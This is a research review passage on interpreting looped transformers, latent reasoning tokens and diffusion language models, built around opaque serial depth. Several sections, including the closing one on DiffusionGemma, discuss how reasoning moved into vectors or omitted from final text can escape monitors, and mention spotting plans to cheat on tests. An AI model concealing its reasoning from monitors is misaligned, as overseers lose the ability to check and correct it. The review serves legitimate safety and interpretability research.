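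In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) found clearer steps in small models trained to follow links around a cycle of 16 nodes. They trained a probe for each node along the route. In a four-layer model looped eight times, the nodes became readable one after another over the loops. An ordinary 32-layer model learned the task only with a lower learning rate or extra supervision of its intermediate layers. When it was trained at the lower rate and tested on four-step questions, none of the later nodes was readable in the first 25 layers, but all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30. Patching showed that the looped model's answers depended on these intermediate states, even though training had rewarded only the output of the last layer.

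In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) found no such steps in a looped model with 30 million parameters that followed chains of made-up facts. The intermediate facts never appeared when the model's states were read through its own output matrix. The answer's lead over the best alternative typically jumped by more than six logits in a single loop. Longer chains took more loops, so the model probably worked through the chain in a form that this readout doesn't detect. Trained probes, which Sesodia and colleagues used, might have found the intermediate steps here too.

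Training also affects how well a readout works. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that the logit lens matched Ouro's final output at 1% to 7% of positions in the middle of a loop, but at 64% to 71% at the ends of loops, where training had applied the prediction loss. For Huginn, the lens matched at 15% to 25% of positions throughout the loop. Huginn's developers had varied the number of loops in training, so its output matrix had to work with states from many depths. This uniformity is hard to reconcile with the sharp differences between layers that Lu and colleagues found, and the result comes from only eight prompts.

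### What normalisation hides from the readout

Most language models normalise the state before decoding it, so the vectors (3, 4) and (300, 400) give the same prediction. Many looped models are also pre-norm, so the length of the residual stream carries over from one loop to the next. If the next loop adds (4, −3) to both vectors, the first turns by 45 degrees and the second by about half a degree. The length therefore doesn't affect the current prediction, but it limits how much later loops can change that prediction.

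Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, show why applying a prediction loss after every loop does not control this length. If $L$ is the loss and $H$ the state, a readout that ignores length gives

$$\nabla_H L\cdot H=0,$$

so the loss at that loop exerts no pressure on the length. Losses at later loops can do so indirectly, but their effect weakens as the vector grows. In a model with 44 million parameters, the average length after four loops was about 39,000 with a normalised readout and 44 without normalisation. Additional loops barely improved the predictions of the model with long vectors.

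Rescaling each state to its length after the first loop changed the loss by only 0.0004, so the growth in length carried almost no useful information. An analyst measuring how far the raw vector moves could mistake this growth for continuing computation. Lam-Muir had interpreted changes in the state's speed as a sign of when the model settled on its answer, but withdrew this interpretation after finding that they reflected changes in length. After the answer appeared, 96% of the squared movement was along the state's own direction, where it had almost no effect on the logits.

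A readout can also fail without a large change in the state's length. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, removed the normalisation that Ouro applies between loops but kept the one before the final readout. This lowered Ouro-2.6B's accuracy after four loops from 64.2% to zero on true-or-false questions about logic circuits, although the state's length had at most about doubled. Accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing because the model no longer produced either answer.

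A newly trained probe recovered the answer 55.6% of the time, close to the 51.9% of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The answer was therefore no longer linearly readable in the altered loop, so the output matrix was not the only cause of the damage. Small models that Viakhirev and colleagues trained without this normalisation from the start did at least as well as those trained with it. Changing the loop damaged Ouro because the rest of the model had adapted to the original, and any experiment that alters a loop carries the same risk.

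### Decoding latent reasoning tokens

Coconut and CODI are training methods that create a different kind of loop. An ordinary reasoning model writes a word and then reads it back as its next input, while a Coconut or CODI model feeds back its final vector without choosing a word. It processes a fixed number of these vectors, called latent tokens, and then writes its answer.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B with both methods, using six latent tokens. They first stopped the reasoning early to see whether the answer changed. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer even with no latent tokens. Earlier work had claimed that these tokens search through possible solutions in parallel. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer with or without latent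 reasoning, the two modes scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other on the puzzles, so the advantage of latent reasoning models probably came from their training.

The rest of the study used arithmetic problems because they did require latent tokens. In one problem, the model must calculate how long Carmen spends on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded each latent token into its ten most likely words and searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in each step. In GPT-2 trained with Coconut, they found 30, 40 and 70 in the right order.

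This model's latent tokens contained a complete expected solution for 54% of its correct answers. The share rose to 65% when other valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the search could also use numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65% to 71% under the most lenient criterion. For wrong answers, the range was 24% to 36%. Solutions borrowed from other problems matched 2% to 8% of the time, even when a match with any of five counted, so chance explains few of the matches.

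In a second method, which doesn't require a known solution, researchers propose a calculation that could have produced the number in a latent token. They then change one of the inputs in the question and check whether the decoded number changes as the calculation predicts. For GPT-2 with Coconut, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify a full solution for 93% of correct answers if at least one of three checks per step had to succeed, and for 67% if all three did. These figures were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower when Coconut was used with Llama instead of GPT-2.

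They answer the title's question with a qualified yes. The checks show that latent tokens track the expected quantities, but not that the model's answer depends on those tokens. Testing that would require intervening on the tokens. Both training methods used written solutions, which may be why the latent tokens decode so well. Models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, including looped ones, may be harder to interpret.

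### What written reasoning exposes

A model's written reasoning isn't always faithful, but a long calculation has to pass through it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures how much computation can happen unseen by opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent operations between two points that people can read. A 30-layer model that writes 100 words of reasoning, one token each, has at most 30 layers between one word and the next. If the model passed on vectors instead of words, the chain could be 3,000 layers long.

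A reader of written reasoning can spot a plan to cheat on a test without training a probe or knowing what to look for. Developers can also have another model monitor the text. The methods for decoding latent tokens are much narrower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method worked only on arithmetic with numbers that fit in a single token, and it required rerunning the model on altered questions. Blayney and colleagues, who study looped models to improve them, warn that moving reasoning into vectors gives up control as well as interpretability.

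### Dictionaries for masked and unmasked text

A diffusion language model starts with a stretch of masked positions. At each step it predicts all the missing tokens, keeps some and masks the rest again. Attention runs in both directions, so a later word can influence an earlier one. The model recomputes every vector at every step, whereas an ordinary transformer computes each token's vectors only once.

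In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They masked random parts of ordinary text, ran each model once on the masked text, and collected activations from six layers. Activations at a masked position encode a guess based on the surrounding words, while those at an unmasked position also encode information about the position's own token. They therefore trained one autoencoder on masked positions and another on unmasked ones, each with about 16,000 features.

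The researchers measured how much of the activations' variance the reconstructions captured, and how much the model's loss changed when a reconstruction replaced the original activation. They judged both kinds of dictionary accurate enough for analysis. In an ordinary language model, the replacement usually raises the loss. In Dream's early layers, reconstructions from dictionaries with few active features lowered it. This effect was absent or much weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B, the ordinary model used for comparison. A reconstruction that improves the predictions has changed the model's computation, so the lower loss is not evidence that the reconstruction is faithful.

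To steer the models, Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activations at each of 30 steps. They did this at every position in Dream, but only at positions that were still masked in LLaDA. The score in the table is the gain in the intended concept plus 0.3 times the relative improvement in fluency.

| Layer | Qwen-2.5-7B | Dream, unmasked dictionary | Dream, masked dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
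| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The team reports that steering was typically 2 to 10 times as effective in the deep layers of diffusion models. For Dream, the difference was large only at layer 27, where steering Qwen failed. At layer 23 the ratio was at most 1.6, and at layer 14 steering worked better in Qwen. Steering the diffusion model at every step also gives the change more chances to affect the output, so the comparison doesn't show that the diffusion model's features are better.

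Dictionaries trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained on that version, except at layer 27, which had the best steering scores. An analyst therefore can't safely reuse a base-version dictionary at that layer.

### Features across denoising steps

Wang and colleagues also followed features while Dream solved 800 maths problems in 128 steps each, fixing one token per step. They compared the sets of most active features at a position in consecutive steps by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. If each set has ten features and they share six, the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43.

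The pattern depended on the order in which the model fixed its tokens. In random order, the features changed little from step to step, and accuracy was 8%. When the model fixed its most confident predictions first, accuracy was 56% or 59%, depending on how it measured confidence. With both confidence-based orders, the features at masked positions changed early and settled quickly, while those in deep layers kept changing after the token was fixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that these changes could help predict which order works best, but three orders are too few to establish that.

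A token's features can thus change while the token stays the same, so an analyst has to specify the step. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tracks these changes to find when a topic or sentiment emerges, averaging selected features at each step and subtracting their starting values. However, *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports that diffusion models also represent how far generation has advanced, and that probes can recover this accurately. Some of the difference between early and late steps may therefore reflect how far along the model is instead of what it is writing.

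### Readable steps in DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of masks. At each position, it passes both a token and a vector to the next step. The vector is the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that if these vectors are unreadable, the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. This figure assumes the maximum of 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

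They then restricted each vector to tokens with a probability above 0.03, which left performance on their benchmarks unchanged. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same or a nearby position. If the restricted vectors count as readable, the depth falls to 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also counts the intermediate steps of some diffusion models as readable, but warns that their reasoning will probably be much less legible than ordinary written reasoning.

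The order of a diffusion model's steps can be informative. When DiffusionGemma was asked to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining, it first favoured 9, filled in the explanation, and then changed the answer to 8. An ordinary autoregressive model could not have changed an answer it had already written. In other cases, DiffusionGemma settled on a wrong answer too early and kept it.

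DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same on standard tests of whether a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its written output. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes long responses one block at a time, so it still reasons from left to right between blocks.

The final text of a block can omit a step the model needed to produce it. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that reads only the final text would miss the digit those terms depended on.
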